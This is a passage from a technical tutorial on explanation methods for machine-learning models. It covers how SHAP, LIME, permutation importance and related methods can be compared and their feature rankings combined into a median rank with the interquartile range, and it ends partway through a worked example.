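# Combining feature rankings from several explanation methods, with the interquartile range as a measure of uncertainty

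## Why explanation methods rank the same features differently

A machine-learning model makes predictions from a set of input variables, called features. For example, a model that estimates a patient's risk of diabetes might use age, body mass index and blood pressure. Many models combine dozens of features in ways that nobody can follow by looking at the model itself. Researchers therefore use explanation methods, which give each feature a score for its contribution to the model's predictions or performance. Sorting the features by score gives a ranking, with the highest-scoring feature at rank 1.

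Two explanation methods often rank features differently for the same model and the same data. A feature can come first under one method and last under another. Running only one method hides this, so an analyst may run several and then have to decide what to report. One option is to report the median of the ranks each feature receives, along with the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of those ranks, to show how much the methods differ. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) proposed this for weather models. How useful this summary is depends on why the rankings differ.

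### How each method produces a score

Local scores concern one prediction, such as the risk of one patient, while global scores concern the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. An analyst can easily convert local scores into global ones by computing them for many predictions, dropping the plus and minus signs, and adding up or averaging the results for each feature. Flora and colleagues did this with 50,000 examples from each dataset. If the signs were kept, a feature that pushes half the predictions up and the other half down would score close to zero.

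Permutation importance gives each feature a global score directly. The analyst measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one feature's values among the rows so that they no longer carry information about the outcome, and measures the error again. The feature's score is the increase in error. Because the shuffle is random, analysts usually repeat it, often 20 or 30 times, and average the scores.

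The coefficients of a linear or logistic regression model can serve directly as feature scores. Multiplying the size of a coefficient by the standard deviation of its feature removes the effect of the units, so a distance gets the same score in metres as in kilometres.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who worked together. The players are the features, and the payout is the gap between one prediction and the model's average prediction. To score a feature, SHAP calculates how much the prediction changes when that feature joins a group of other features, then takes a weighted average of the change over all possible groups. These local scores add up exactly to the gap.

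LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) was introduced in the paper *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of one data point, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the feature scores. The analyst chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance, and this choice can change the scores. In the original tests, on models that used at most ten features for any prediction, LIME explanations contained more than 90% of the features the models used. The tests did not check the order of those features.

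Integrated gradients needs a model with usable gradients, usually a neural network. The analyst picks a baseline input, such as all zeros, and the method calculates the slope of the output with respect to each feature at points along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. A feature's score is its average slope multiplied by the difference between its real and baseline values.

These scores measure one of two things, which Flora and colleagues call feature relevance and feature importance. Relevance is a feature's contribution to the model's output, and importance is its contribution to the model's performance. Permutation importance measures importance, since it needs the true outcomes to compute an error. Coefficients, SHAP and LIME measure relevance, as does integrated gradients, which divides up the output without using the true outcomes.

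### Two features in two orders

An invented example shows how this difference alone can reverse a ranking. A model predicts a building's heating demand from two features, cold and wind. Each feature is +1 on days above its average and −1 on days below it, and all four combinations are equally common. The real demand, measured from its average, is 3 × cold + 1 × wind. The model computes 2 × cold + 3 × wind, because it was trained on data from before the owner replaced some draughty windows.

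On a day that is both cold and windy, adding cold to an empty group moves the prediction from 0 to 2, and adding it to a group that already contains wind moves the prediction from 3 to 5. Both changes are 2, so SHAP gives cold a score of 2. By the same steps, it gives wind a score of 3. On other days only the signs of the scores change, so SHAP ranks wind first.

Permutation importance ranks features by how much the model's error increases when their values are shuffled. The model's mean squared error is 5 before shuffling. Shuffling cold raises it to 17 on average, and shuffling wind raises it to 11. The increases are 12 and 6, so cold ranks first.

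| Feature | Weight in real demand | Weight in the model | Mean absolute SHAP score | Error after shuffling | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 3 | 2 | 2 | 17 | 12 |
| Wind | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

In this model, a feature's permutation score equals twice the product of its weight in the model and its true weight, while its SHAP score equals its weight in the model. A strong response to wind therefore gives wind a high SHAP score even if that response is wrong, but a high permutation score only to the extent that real demand also responds to wind. If the model had learned the correct weights, 3 and 1, both methods would have ranked cold first. Both rankings in the table are correct, but they have different uses. A manager who asks why Tuesday's forecast is so high should look at wind, while an engineer who can maintain only one sensor should keep the thermometer.

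Real models show the same disagreement. Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*, compared SHAP with SAGE, which divides a model's performance among the features as SHAP divides a prediction. In their model of frozen roads, the number of days between the date and 10 January tied for first under SHAP, but its SAGE score was less than half that of the top feature. Their explanation is that the date is excellent for ruling out ice in the warmer months but much less useful for predicting which winter days will have it. In a lightning model, one satellite measure of water vapour ranked eighth under SHAP and last of 36 under SAGE, which they attribute to correlated features.

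### How far rankings differ in practice

The first measurements of what is now called the disagreement problem are several years old and concern the models of that time. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Asked what counts as disagreement, most named different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs. Almost nobody wanted to compare the scores themselves, because 24 of the 25 considered a LIME coefficient and a SHAP share of a probability to be different kinds of number. This is a good reason to work with ranks.

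The researchers built six measures from the interviews. Feature agreement is the share of the top-k features (the k highest-ranked) that two rankings have in common, and rank agreement is the share that they also put in the same position. If one method's top three are age, income and debt, and another's are age, debt and savings, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is one third. Two more measures are the same except that they also require the signs to match. Spearman's rank correlation compares whole rankings and runs from 1 for identical rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for exact opposites. The last measure is the share of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

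Krishna and colleagues then applied LIME, a general-purpose form of SHAP, and four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, to six kinds of model and four datasets. Two of the datasets were tables, one was news text and one was photographs. For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features, and rank correlations on news text were mostly below 0.1. On photographs, they ranged from 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, when the features were patches of the image, to 0.001 between integrated gradients and a related method, when the features were single pixels. All these figures are for explanations of single predictions, so they do not carry over directly to global rankings.

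The same researchers also asked how people resolve such disagreements. They showed 25 participants, about half of whom had also been interviewees, pairs of conflicting explanations from the defendant model. Where participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option and one of the gradient methods only 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and almost as many were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Of 14 participants who encountered disagreement in their daily work, seven followed personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to resolve it. The numbers are small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying because people who keep the ranking that looks right will tend to find their expectations confirmed.

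Studies from 2026 suggest that the amount of disagreement between rankings varies greatly from one model to another. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, trained a combination of tree-based models on merged clinical and survey records and ranked its 12 features in three ways. The rank correlation was −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between permutation importance and LIME. With only 12 features, chance could plausibly explain any correlation between about −0.58 and 0.58, a range that includes all three. The paper's introduction gives a different maximum correlation, 0.1086, so the exact values call for some caution.

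The methods disagreed widely on high blood pressure, which ranked 1st under SHAP, 8th under LIME and 12th under permutation importance, but they nearly agreed on smoking, which ranked 8th, 7th and 7th. Kishore and Navaneethan argue from theory that blood pressure matters mostly in combination with high cholesterol and hypertension. SHAP includes such combinations, but LIME's straight-line approximation misses them. When permutation importance shuffles blood pressure, the model can still get much of the same information from the related features. Missing data also distorted the results. Blood-sugar measurements were absent from about 72% of the records, and the researchers filled the gaps with the median. Shuffling a column of mostly identical values changes very little, so the measurements doctors use to diagnose diabetes scored close to zero under permutation importance.

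Hriez (2026), in *A multi-method explainable AI for analyzing hybrid SARIMAX-GRU temperature forecasting*, found nearly the opposite in a simulated data centre. The model was a small neural network that corrects the errors of a statistical temperature forecast, using the ten most recent errors as its features. For the air-inlet sensor, the rankings from SHAP, permutation importance and integrated gradients correlated at 0.88 or higher across nine combinations of room temperature and server load, and in some cases they were identical. Agreement seems easier to reach here because the features are ten readings of one quantity, their influence mostly fades with age, and the forecasts were accurate to within a few hundredths of a degree. As with the heating model, scores for output and scores for performance can differ less when the model's predictions are nearly correct.

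LIME agreed less, with correlations from about 0.44 to 0.85. Hriez reports that LIME gave the most recent error a score of zero in every scenario, although the other methods often ranked that feature first. The scores had been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a zero means last place. In a list of ten features, moving the top one to the bottom and leaving the rest in order cuts the rank correlation from 1 to 0.45. Much of LIME's apparent disagreement may therefore be due to a single feature. The two studies show why an analyst has to measure disagreement on the model at hand instead of relying on a figure from another paper.

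### Where the median rank and its spread come from

Montgomery Flora, Corey Potvin, Amy McGovern and Shawn Handler work in weather research, where forecasters want to know why a model predicts a tornado before they act on the prediction. Their 2022 study had four prediction tasks. Three used output from an experimental American storm-forecasting system. For each predicted 30-minute storm track, a logistic regression model estimated the chance of a tornado, severe hail or severe wind. The fourth task was to predict whether a road surface would be below freezing, using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, with 30 features and observations from two cold seasons.

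They ranked the features of each logistic regression model with nine methods and those of the random forest with ten.

| Ranking method | How it scores a feature | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Backward single-pass permutation | Shuffles one feature and records the loss of performance | Importance |
| Backward multipass permutation | Leaves the top feature shuffled, finds the next, and so on | Importance |
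| Forward single-pass permutation | Starts with all features shuffled, restores one and records the performance | Importance |
| Forward multipass permutation | Leaves the top feature restored, finds the next, and so on | Importance |
| SAGE | Divides the model's performance among the features | Importance |
| Gini importance (random forest only) | Adds up how well splits on the feature separate the two outcomes | Importance |
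| Coefficients (logistic regression only) | Multiplies the size of the coefficient by the feature's standard deviation | Relevance |
| SHAP | Adds up absolute local scores | Relevance |
| LIME | Adds up absolute local scores | Relevance |
| Accumulated local effects | Records how much the average prediction varies over the feature's range | Relevance |
| Tree interpreter (random forest only) | Follows each example down the trees and credits each change in the prediction to the feature at that split | Relevance |

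For the tornado model, both backward permutation methods ranked the north–south wind near the ground first, accumulated local effects ranked the length of the storm track first, and the other methods ranked low-level rotation first. A meteorologist could defend any of the three, and Flora and colleagues warn that relying on a single explanation invites confirmation bias. The methods agreed better on which features belonged in the top ten than on their exact ranks. Flora and colleagues therefore advise putting less weight on exact ranks, taking the median rank over all the methods, and displaying the IQR "as a measure of ranking uncertainty". They used median ranks to choose the three features in each dataset whose effects they plotted, and they left the fuller demonstration to a companion paper, Part 2.

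In the 2024 journal version, Flora and colleagues kept the definitions of relevance and importance, the discussion of correlated features and their free software package, scikit-explain, but dropped the agreement scores, the median rank and the IQR. They also replaced the long list of methods with two, SHAP and SAGE, and applied them to severe wind, frozen roads and lightning. They argue that SHAP already covers LIME and the tree interpreter as special or approximate cases, and that SAGE does the same for the permutation methods. A gap between a feature's SHAP and SAGE ranks, like that of the date in the road model, then becomes a clue to how the model works, whereas a median would have hidden it. If they are right about the overlap, pooling nine or ten methods also counts some ideas several times.

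## Choosing which explanation methods to combine

The median rank and the IQR both depend on which methods are combined. Adding a second version of one method, or dropping a method that gives unusual results, can change both even though the model has not changed. An analyst should therefore choose the methods before seeing any rankings, if possible. Otherwise it is easy to keep only the methods that give the expected answer.

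### Checking that the methods are comparable

Two methods can rank features differently only because the analyst ran them with different settings. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed methods that divide a single prediction among its features, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. They argue that a disagreement between two such methods is informative about the model only to the extent that their settings match. For a combined ranking, the methods need to use the same model output, data, feature definitions, baseline and way of removing a feature.

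The model output matters because a classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and then converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, proved that a feature can raise the raw score of a class and still lower its probability, because it raises the scores of other classes by more. One method applied to the raw score and another applied to the probability can therefore both be right when they give this feature opposite signs.

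The data matter because a model may rely on a feature only under certain conditions. In Part 1 of their study, Flora and colleagues give the example of a road model that relies heavily on temperatures below −10 °C to predict ice. If the test data run mostly from −5 to 5 °C, scores computed on them won't reflect this reliance. Methods can also define features differently. One may treat a building's region as a single feature, while another scores four yes/no columns, one per region. The analyst has to combine those four scores into one before ranking.

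Sarpong and Commey show the effect of the baseline with a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If the baseline sets both features to 0, integrated gradients gives each a score of ½. If the baseline sets the first feature to 1 and the second to 0, the scores become 0 and 1, because only the second feature changes between the baseline and the input. Changing only the baseline therefore changes the ranking from a tie to a clear order.

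The last setting is how a method removes a feature from a model that still requires a value for it. Marginal removal replaces the feature's value with values from other rows, regardless of the remaining features, so a July temperature may be paired with 30 centimetres of snow. Conditional removal uses only values that fit the remaining features. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) recommends marginal methods for auditing or debugging a model and conditional methods for learning about the data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the version of SHAP for tree-based models offers two ways of removing features, which give different scores whenever features are correlated. Readers therefore cannot know from the name "SHAP" alone which scores the analyst computed.

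The nine-method comparison by Flora and colleagues would not fully pass this test. Their SHAP scores came from a variant that groups correlated features, while their SAGE scores assumed that features are independent. A gap between a feature's SHAP and SAGE ranks could therefore come from how each method treats correlated features, as well as from the difference between relevance and importance.

Even with matching settings, some disagreement may be random error, because many methods estimate their scores from samples. Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing each method with a longer run of itself before concluding that two methods really disagree.

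### Learning from a deliberate difference

A strict comparability test leaves little to combine, because two methods that match in every setting are nearly the same calculation and their agreement is unsurprising. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) give a reason to allow some differences. They prove that when methods explain the same thing (single predictions, the variance of the predictions, or the model's performance), any remaining disagreement comes from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and from dependence between features.

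Their example is a model that computes 3 × X1 × X2 + X3 + 2 × X4, where X2 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If a method scores X1 with X2 unknown, the positive and negative effects cancel and X1 gets zero. If a method scores X1 with all the other features known, X1 gets the whole term, 3 × X1 × X2. When features are ranked by the average size of their scores over the data, X1 ties for last place in the first case and for first place in the second. X3 and X4 are dependent. X4 tends to be high when X3 is high, so conditional removal gives X4 some additional credit for what it reveals about X3, while marginal removal does not.

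GRANITE, the method that Herbinger and colleagues built on this result, splits the data into regions where two chosen methods agree better. In the example, splitting on X2 removes the disagreement about X1 entirely. Herbinger and colleagues also tested GRANITE on hourly bicycle rentals, with three kinds of model and four pairs of methods. A single split left 21–42% of the original disagreement, and up to three successive splits left 2–16%. The algorithm chooses splits to reduce disagreement, but they measured the reduction on data it had not used. In one analysis, whether a day was a working day mattered only through interactions, such as the rush-hour peaks on working days. Separate rankings for working days and days off would show this, which a median rank for that feature would hide. The approach works less well when effects change gradually, because it may need many regions.

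These results suggest a less strict rule than Sarpong and Commey's. The output, the data and the feature definitions should always match across methods. An analyst can let the methods differ in how they remove features or handle interactions, but should change one of these at a time so that the cause of a wide spread is known. If everything differs at once, as it does when an analyst runs a software package's default settings, the analyst can't tell which difference caused the spread.

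### Mixing importance and relevance

Combining importance and relevance methods breaks the rule that all methods should explain the same thing. Herbinger and colleagues do not count differences between these two kinds of method as disagreement. In the heating model from the previous section, permutation importance and SHAP rank cold and wind in opposite orders, so both features have a median rank of 1.5, a tie that helps neither the manager nor the engineer.

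The combined ranking also depends on how many methods of each type are included. Flora and colleagues applied nine methods to their storm models, five that measure importance and four that measure relevance. If the methods within each group agreed but the two groups disagreed, the median would be the importance ranking. Leaving out SAGE and one permutation method would make it the relevance ranking.

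The main reason to mix methods is that no single score covers everything a reader might want to know. A feature that ranks high on both kinds of score has a strong effect on the predictions and also makes them more accurate, so it is a safe choice for further study. Flora and colleagues used their medians this way. They also found that methods from different groups disagreed about as much, on average, as methods in general, so the difference between importance and relevance cannot be the only cause of disagreement in their data.

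A median that mixes importance and relevance methods is reasonable for shortlisting features to examine. For other purposes, it is better to compute a separate median for each type of method and show the two side by side.

Explanation methods can measure different kinds of importance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines three: how much a feature improves predictions on its own, how much it adds when all the other features are already available, and how much it adds on average over every possible order of adding features. Suppose a building has two identical thermometers and a wind gauge. Using one or both thermometers reduces the prediction error by 10, and adding the wind gauge always reduces it by 4.

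| Kind of importance | Each thermometer | Wind gauge | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 10 | 4 | The thermometers |
| Added after everything else | 0 | 4 | The wind gauge |
| Averaged over all orders | 5 | 4 | The thermometers |

Forward single-pass permutation roughly measures a feature's importance on its own, backward single-pass permutation what it adds after all the other features, and SAGE its average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. The best choice depends on the analyst's decision. For example, someone deciding whether to remove one sensor and keep the rest needs backward single-pass permutation (the second row of the table).

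### Avoiding extra votes for one method

The median counts each ranking equally, so an analyst who includes four versions of one method counts that method four times. Four of the nine storm rankings came from permutation methods. These rankings overlap partly because the multipass methods begin with the single-pass calculation, so a single-pass method and its multipass version always have the same top feature. Including several permutation rankings pulls the median towards the permutation result and can also narrow the IQR, as a worked example in the next section shows.

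Methods with different names can also overlap. Sarpong and Commey explain that one common way of computing SHAP scores, like LIME, fits a linear model to altered copies of a data point, but uses a particular set of weights. For logistic regression, Flora and colleagues expect SHAP, coefficients and backward single-pass permutation to rank features identically when the features are independent. In the heating example, permutation importance matched SHAP only when the model had learned the correct weights, so this expectation also depends on the model being well fitted. When both conditions hold, agreement among the three methods adds little evidence beyond what one of them provides.

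The simplest remedy is to keep one method from each family. The later tutorial by Flora and colleagues does this with SHAP and SAGE. With only two methods, the median is the average of the two ranks and the IQR means little, so printing both ranks is clearer.

The other remedy is to keep all the methods and give each family a total weight of one, so that four permutation methods would each have a weight of a quarter. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) instead uses weights to combine explanations according to several measures of quality, including faithfulness and stability. Quality weights alone would not correct for duplicates, since two copies of a good method would both receive a high weight.

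Both remedies require deciding which methods belong together, and a shared name is a poor guide. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the hail model. The maximum radar reflectivity between 3 and 5 kilometres up tied for the best median rank, but the forward permutation methods ranked it among the worst features. The model had learned the wrong direction for this feature and used it to offset the effects of other, closely correlated features. Backward permutation shuffles only this feature, which removes the correction and hurts the model. Forward permutation leaves only this feature unshuffled, so it has nothing to correct. The two methods therefore belong in different families here, although both work by shuffling.

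It is safer to group methods by how they calculate their scores, including how they treat the other features while scoring one, than by how similar their results are. Two very different methods may agree when both are right.

### Testing which methods are faithful

Some methods may simply describe the model badly, and including them would widen the IQR for no good reason. In Part 2, Flora and colleagues tried to identify these methods by measuring faithfulness, which they define as how well a feature's score corresponds to its contribution to the model's performance. Nobody knows the true ranking for a weather model, so they borrowed an indirect test from the researchers who introduced SAGE:

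1. Compute every feature's score with each explanation method, using the original model.
2. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the features, from a single feature up to all but one.
3. Train a new model on each subset and measure its performance.
4. For each explanation method, add up the scores of the features in each subset.
5. Check whether subsets with higher total scores produce better models.

For the last step, they used a rank correlation and the fit of a smooth curve. An ordinary linear correlation would have been misleading because performance rises steeply with the first few useful features and then levels off. About 30 of the 113 storm features, and about 10 of the 30 road features, accounted for most of the performance. Most methods scored those features highly, so most did well on the test, with only small differences between them.

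SHAP was among the best methods on all four datasets, and SAGE did worst. Flora and colleagues think SHAP probably did better than SAGE because their SHAP scores group correlated features. Coefficients did well on the three storm datasets. Backward single-pass permutation also did well, especially on the road data. Forward single-pass permutation was weak, and so were Gini importance and the tree interpreter on the road data.

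They then repeated the test on smaller sets of features, after removing many of the correlated ones. Coefficients, SHAP and backward single-pass permutation were consistently among the best methods. Accumulated local effects, forward single-pass and backward multipass permutation were among the worst. Forward multipass permutation was a top method for the hail, wind and road models but one of the worst for the tornado model, so how well a method does on one model doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on another.

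Which method performs best also depends on the test. For each method, Flora and colleagues also trained one model on the 15 highest-ranked features and another on the 15 lowest-ranked in the storm datasets, then compared the models' performance. The gap was largest with LIME for hail and with forward multipass permutation for wind. On one of the storm datasets, SHAP did poorly on this test but was among the best in the subset test. Sarpong and Commey describe similar conflicts in earlier research, where the best method by one measure of faithfulness was often the worst by another.

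### Whether the faithful methods agree more

Flora and colleagues next tested whether leaving out the less faithful methods would reduce the spread of the ranks. They took the three methods that did best in the subset test and measured the spread of their ranks for the top ten features, giving more weight to features near the top. They then computed the average spread over every possible set of three methods (84 sets for the storm models). The ranking uncertainty ratio is the first spread divided by this average. A ratio below 1 means that the three most faithful methods agree more than sets of three do on average.

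| Original dataset | Ranking uncertainty ratio |
|---|---|
| Severe hail | 0.20 |
| Tornado | 0.68 |
| Severe wind | About 1 |
| Frozen roads | 1.02 |

The spread for hail was one fifth of what three methods would show on average, and the spread for tornadoes was about two thirds. Flora and colleagues conclude that less faithful methods had probably inflated the disagreement on these two datasets. The methods already agreed well on the road data, so there was little disagreement to reduce. The wind result fits their explanation less well, because the original spread was also large but choosing the most faithful methods hardly reduced it.

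A low ratio could also mean that the three best methods are alike. SHAP and coefficients both performed well on the storm data. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the distance of its value from the average. The average size of that score is almost the same as the coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation, which is how Flora and colleagues scored coefficients. Logistic regression is close enough to a linear model that the two methods should often agree, whether or not they are faithful.

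Their own results include two methods that agreed without being faithful. In Part 1, Flora and colleagues found that SAGE and forward single-pass permutation agreed perfectly on the top ten features' ranks for all three storm models, counting ranks one place apart as a match. In the later faithfulness test, SAGE did worst and forward single-pass permutation was also weak. A set of three methods that includes this pair might well have a ratio below 1 too. A fairer comparison would use sets of methods that are just as similar to one another but less faithful, and they did not report one.

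The weighting may also exaggerate the hail result. It counts features with a median rank of 1 heavily, and the reflectivity feature had that median but also some ranks near the bottom. Leaving out the forward methods would sharply reduce the measured spread, but it would also hide that the model uses this feature only as a correction.

### What retraining measures

A deeper problem with the faithfulness test is that it compares scores from one model with the performance of 5,000 others. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a model that uses only the first of two features, although a new model trained on the second is just as accurate. An explanation that gives all the credit to the first feature is correct for the original model but would fail a retraining test. *EvalAttAI* (2023) makes the same objection to retraining in tests of image explanations.

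In the heating example, a model retrained on cold alone has a mean squared error of 1, compared with 9 for a model retrained on wind alone. The test therefore favours methods that rank cold first. SHAP would fail it by ranking wind first, even though the existing model responds more strongly to wind. Permutation importance would pass, but only because this model makes some use of cold. If the model ignored cold, permutation importance would correctly rank wind first and also fail.

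Flora and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that because their test retrains the model, it does not fully measure what matters to the original model, and because the scores still come from the original model, it does not fully measure what matters to any good model. This distinction mattered for the hail model. Reflectivity was important to the original model, but they could drop it, along with many other features, and train a new model that performed almost as well.

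An analyst could avoid retraining by keeping the original model and shuffling the features outside each subset, but this would create combinations of values that were not in the training data. It would also favour permutation importance, which shuffles features too. Cai and colleagues propose a compromise for neural networks. They keep only the highest-ranked features, freeze most of the network and retrain just its final layer, so that the test stays closer to the original model. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is also about 100 times faster than full retraining. Logistic regression and random forests have no earlier layers to freeze, so the method cannot be used for the weather models.

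Retraining tests are most useful for finding features that would help a new model, because that is close to what they measure. When the aim is to explain an existing model, a poor result on these tests is a reason to examine a method more closely but not enough to exclude it. A known fault is a better reason to exclude one. For example, Gini importance tends to favour features with many distinct values, whatever their real contribution. An analyst who leaves out a method after seeing its ranking can compute the median and IQR with and without it to see how much the exclusion changes the results.

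## Computing the median rank and the interquartile range

Once an analyst has chosen the methods, the calculation takes six steps:

1. Give each feature one global score under each method.
2. Sort the scores within each method and rank the features from 1 downwards.
3. Settle ties, including those between features with a score of zero.
4. Take the median and the quartiles of each feature's ranks.
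5. Sort the features by median rank.
6. Plot the medians, with a bar from the first quartile to the third.

A spreadsheet can do all of this, with one row per feature and one column per method. But most of the steps discard some information, and several involve choices that change the result.

### Turning local scores into global ones

For local methods such as SHAP and LIME, the analyst takes the absolute values of each feature's scores and then sums or averages them across predictions. Summing and averaging give the same ranking, since each feature's total is its average multiplied by the number of predictions.

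Without the signs, the ranking no longer shows whether a feature raises or lowers the predictions. The hail model from the previous section had learned the wrong direction for radar reflectivity, but the feature's median rank of 1 doesn't show this. Flora and colleagues could see the error because they also plotted how the predictions changed as reflectivity rose, alongside how often hail actually occurred.

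Scores that measure performance should keep their signs. A negative permutation score means that the model did slightly better after the feature was shuffled, usually by chance. Dropping the minus sign could make a useless feature look useful, so negative scores should stay at the bottom of the ranking.

An average also hides how much a feature's scores vary between predictions. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who used explanation software. All ten relied on rankings made from average absolute scores, and some knew that such rankings can miss a feature that is rarely present but has a large effect when it is.

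Suppose a medical model uses blood pressure and a rare genetic marker. Blood pressure raises the predicted risk by 1 percentage point for half the patients and lowers it by 1 point for the other half. The marker adds 20 points for the 2 patients in 100 who carry it. SHAP measures effects relative to the average prediction, so the marker gets a score of 19.6 for each carrier and −0.4 for everyone else.

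| Summary of the SHAP scores | Blood pressure | Genetic marker | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute score | 1 | 0.78 | Blood pressure |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2.8 | Genetic marker |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 2 | 20 | Genetic marker |

scikit-explain's *Comparing Different Ranking Methods*, a guide to the software that Flora and Handler wrote, offers two summaries for SHAP: the sum of the absolute scores and the standard deviation. For accumulated local effects it uses the standard deviation and warns that outliers can distort it. In their 2022 study, Flora and colleagues used absolute sums for SHAP and standard deviations for accumulated local effects. Some of the disagreement between those two rankings may therefore come from the way they summarised the scores.

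Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. If a model treats older patients quite differently from younger ones, but older patients are a small part of the data, the average will barely show it. Okeson and colleagues see this as a particular problem when people use explanations to check a model for unfairness. Running the whole procedure separately for each group would show such differences.

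Okeson and colleagues also showed seven developers four rankings, each summarising the same SHAP scores in a different way. The developers noticed more about the model's behaviour and became less certain that they understood it, but they worried about how long the comparison would take. Comparing summaries is a good way to study one method, but only one of the four rankings should go into the median.

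### Ranking the scores

Ranks do not depend on the units of the scores, so the scores can be sorted without rescaling. However, ranking discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. Scores of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.01 become ranks 1, 2 and 3, and so do scores of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01.

This matters most when many features contribute about equally. If 20 features have nearly the same score under every method, tiny differences can put any of them anywhere from 1st to 20th. Their IQRs may then be wide even though the methods hardly disagree about the scores. For this reason, Flora and colleagues counted ranks one place apart as a match when they measured agreement, but the median and the IQR are computed without this tolerance.

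Random error can also change which of two close scores ranks higher. Flora and colleagues shuffled each feature 30 times and averaged the results before ranking, so each permutation method still contributed a single ranking.

Repeated runs of a single method measure how stable that method is. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) runs LIME many times on resampled data and reports each feature's mean rank with a measure of its uncertainty. A wide spread across these runs means that LIME is unstable, whereas a wide IQR in the weather study means that different methods disagree.

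Giving each score a lower and an upper bound is one way to avoid reading too much into small gaps. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) does this to allow for uncertainty in the values stored in a decision tree's leaves. In its experiments, one feature ranks above another only if its lower bound is higher than the other's upper bound. When some neighbouring features are too close to separate, it may still be possible to sort the features into tiers.

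The tiers are not always obvious. Suppose three features have bounds of 0.30 to 0.40, 0.25 to 0.35, and 0.20 to 0.28. The first feature's range is entirely above the third's, but the second's overlaps both, so the second feature could go into either tier.

### Settling ties and zero scores

Exact ties are most common among features with an importance score of zero. For example, the logistic regression models in the weather study were trained with a penalty that can set the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero, and those features cannot be ranked against each other by coefficient.

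*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes another source of zeros. Integrated gradients and two similar methods for neural networks give a feature a score of zero whenever its value is zero. This happens often when a category, such as a building's region, becomes a set of yes/no columns, because all but one of those columns are zero in each row. The same columns may still strongly affect the model's predictions in other rows. Averaging over many predictions removes most of these zeros, so they mainly affect rankings for a single prediction.

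If three of eight features tie at zero, they share places 6, 7 and 8. An analyst can give each of them the average place, 7, or the best place, 6. The choice makes a bigger difference in larger datasets. If 80 of 113 features tie at zero, each gets a rank of 73.5 under the average rule but 34 under the best-place rule. A feature that scores zero under a few methods could therefore have a much wider IQR under the average rule.

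Many sorting functions leave tied features in column order, which can create false agreement. If every method gives the same three features a score of zero, column order might rank them 6th, 7th and 8th every time. Each feature then has an IQR of zero, and the methods appear to agree on an order that came only from the columns. Giving tied features the average of their ranks is safer, since all three then have a median rank of 7 and are shown as tied.

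Some methods leave features unranked. scikit-explain's *Comparing Feature Ranking Methods*, a newer guide to the same software, sets multipass permutation to stop after ten features, which is enough for a plot of the top ten. To compute a median over all the features, the analyst should let the method run to the end or treat the remaining features as tied.

### An example with eight features and seven methods

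Suppose that seven methods (M1 to M7) rank eight features (A to H) without ties. From most to least important, the orders are BACDEFGH, ABDCEFHG, ABCEDGFH, ABEDCFGH, ACDEFGBH, ADCEFHGB and ADECGFHB. The table shows each feature's rank under each method.

| Feature | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M6 | M7 | Median | Quartiles | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
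| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 and 7.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 and 4 | 1.5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 and 4.5 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 and 6 | 0.5 |
| G | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 and 7 | 1 |
| H | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 and 8 | 1 |

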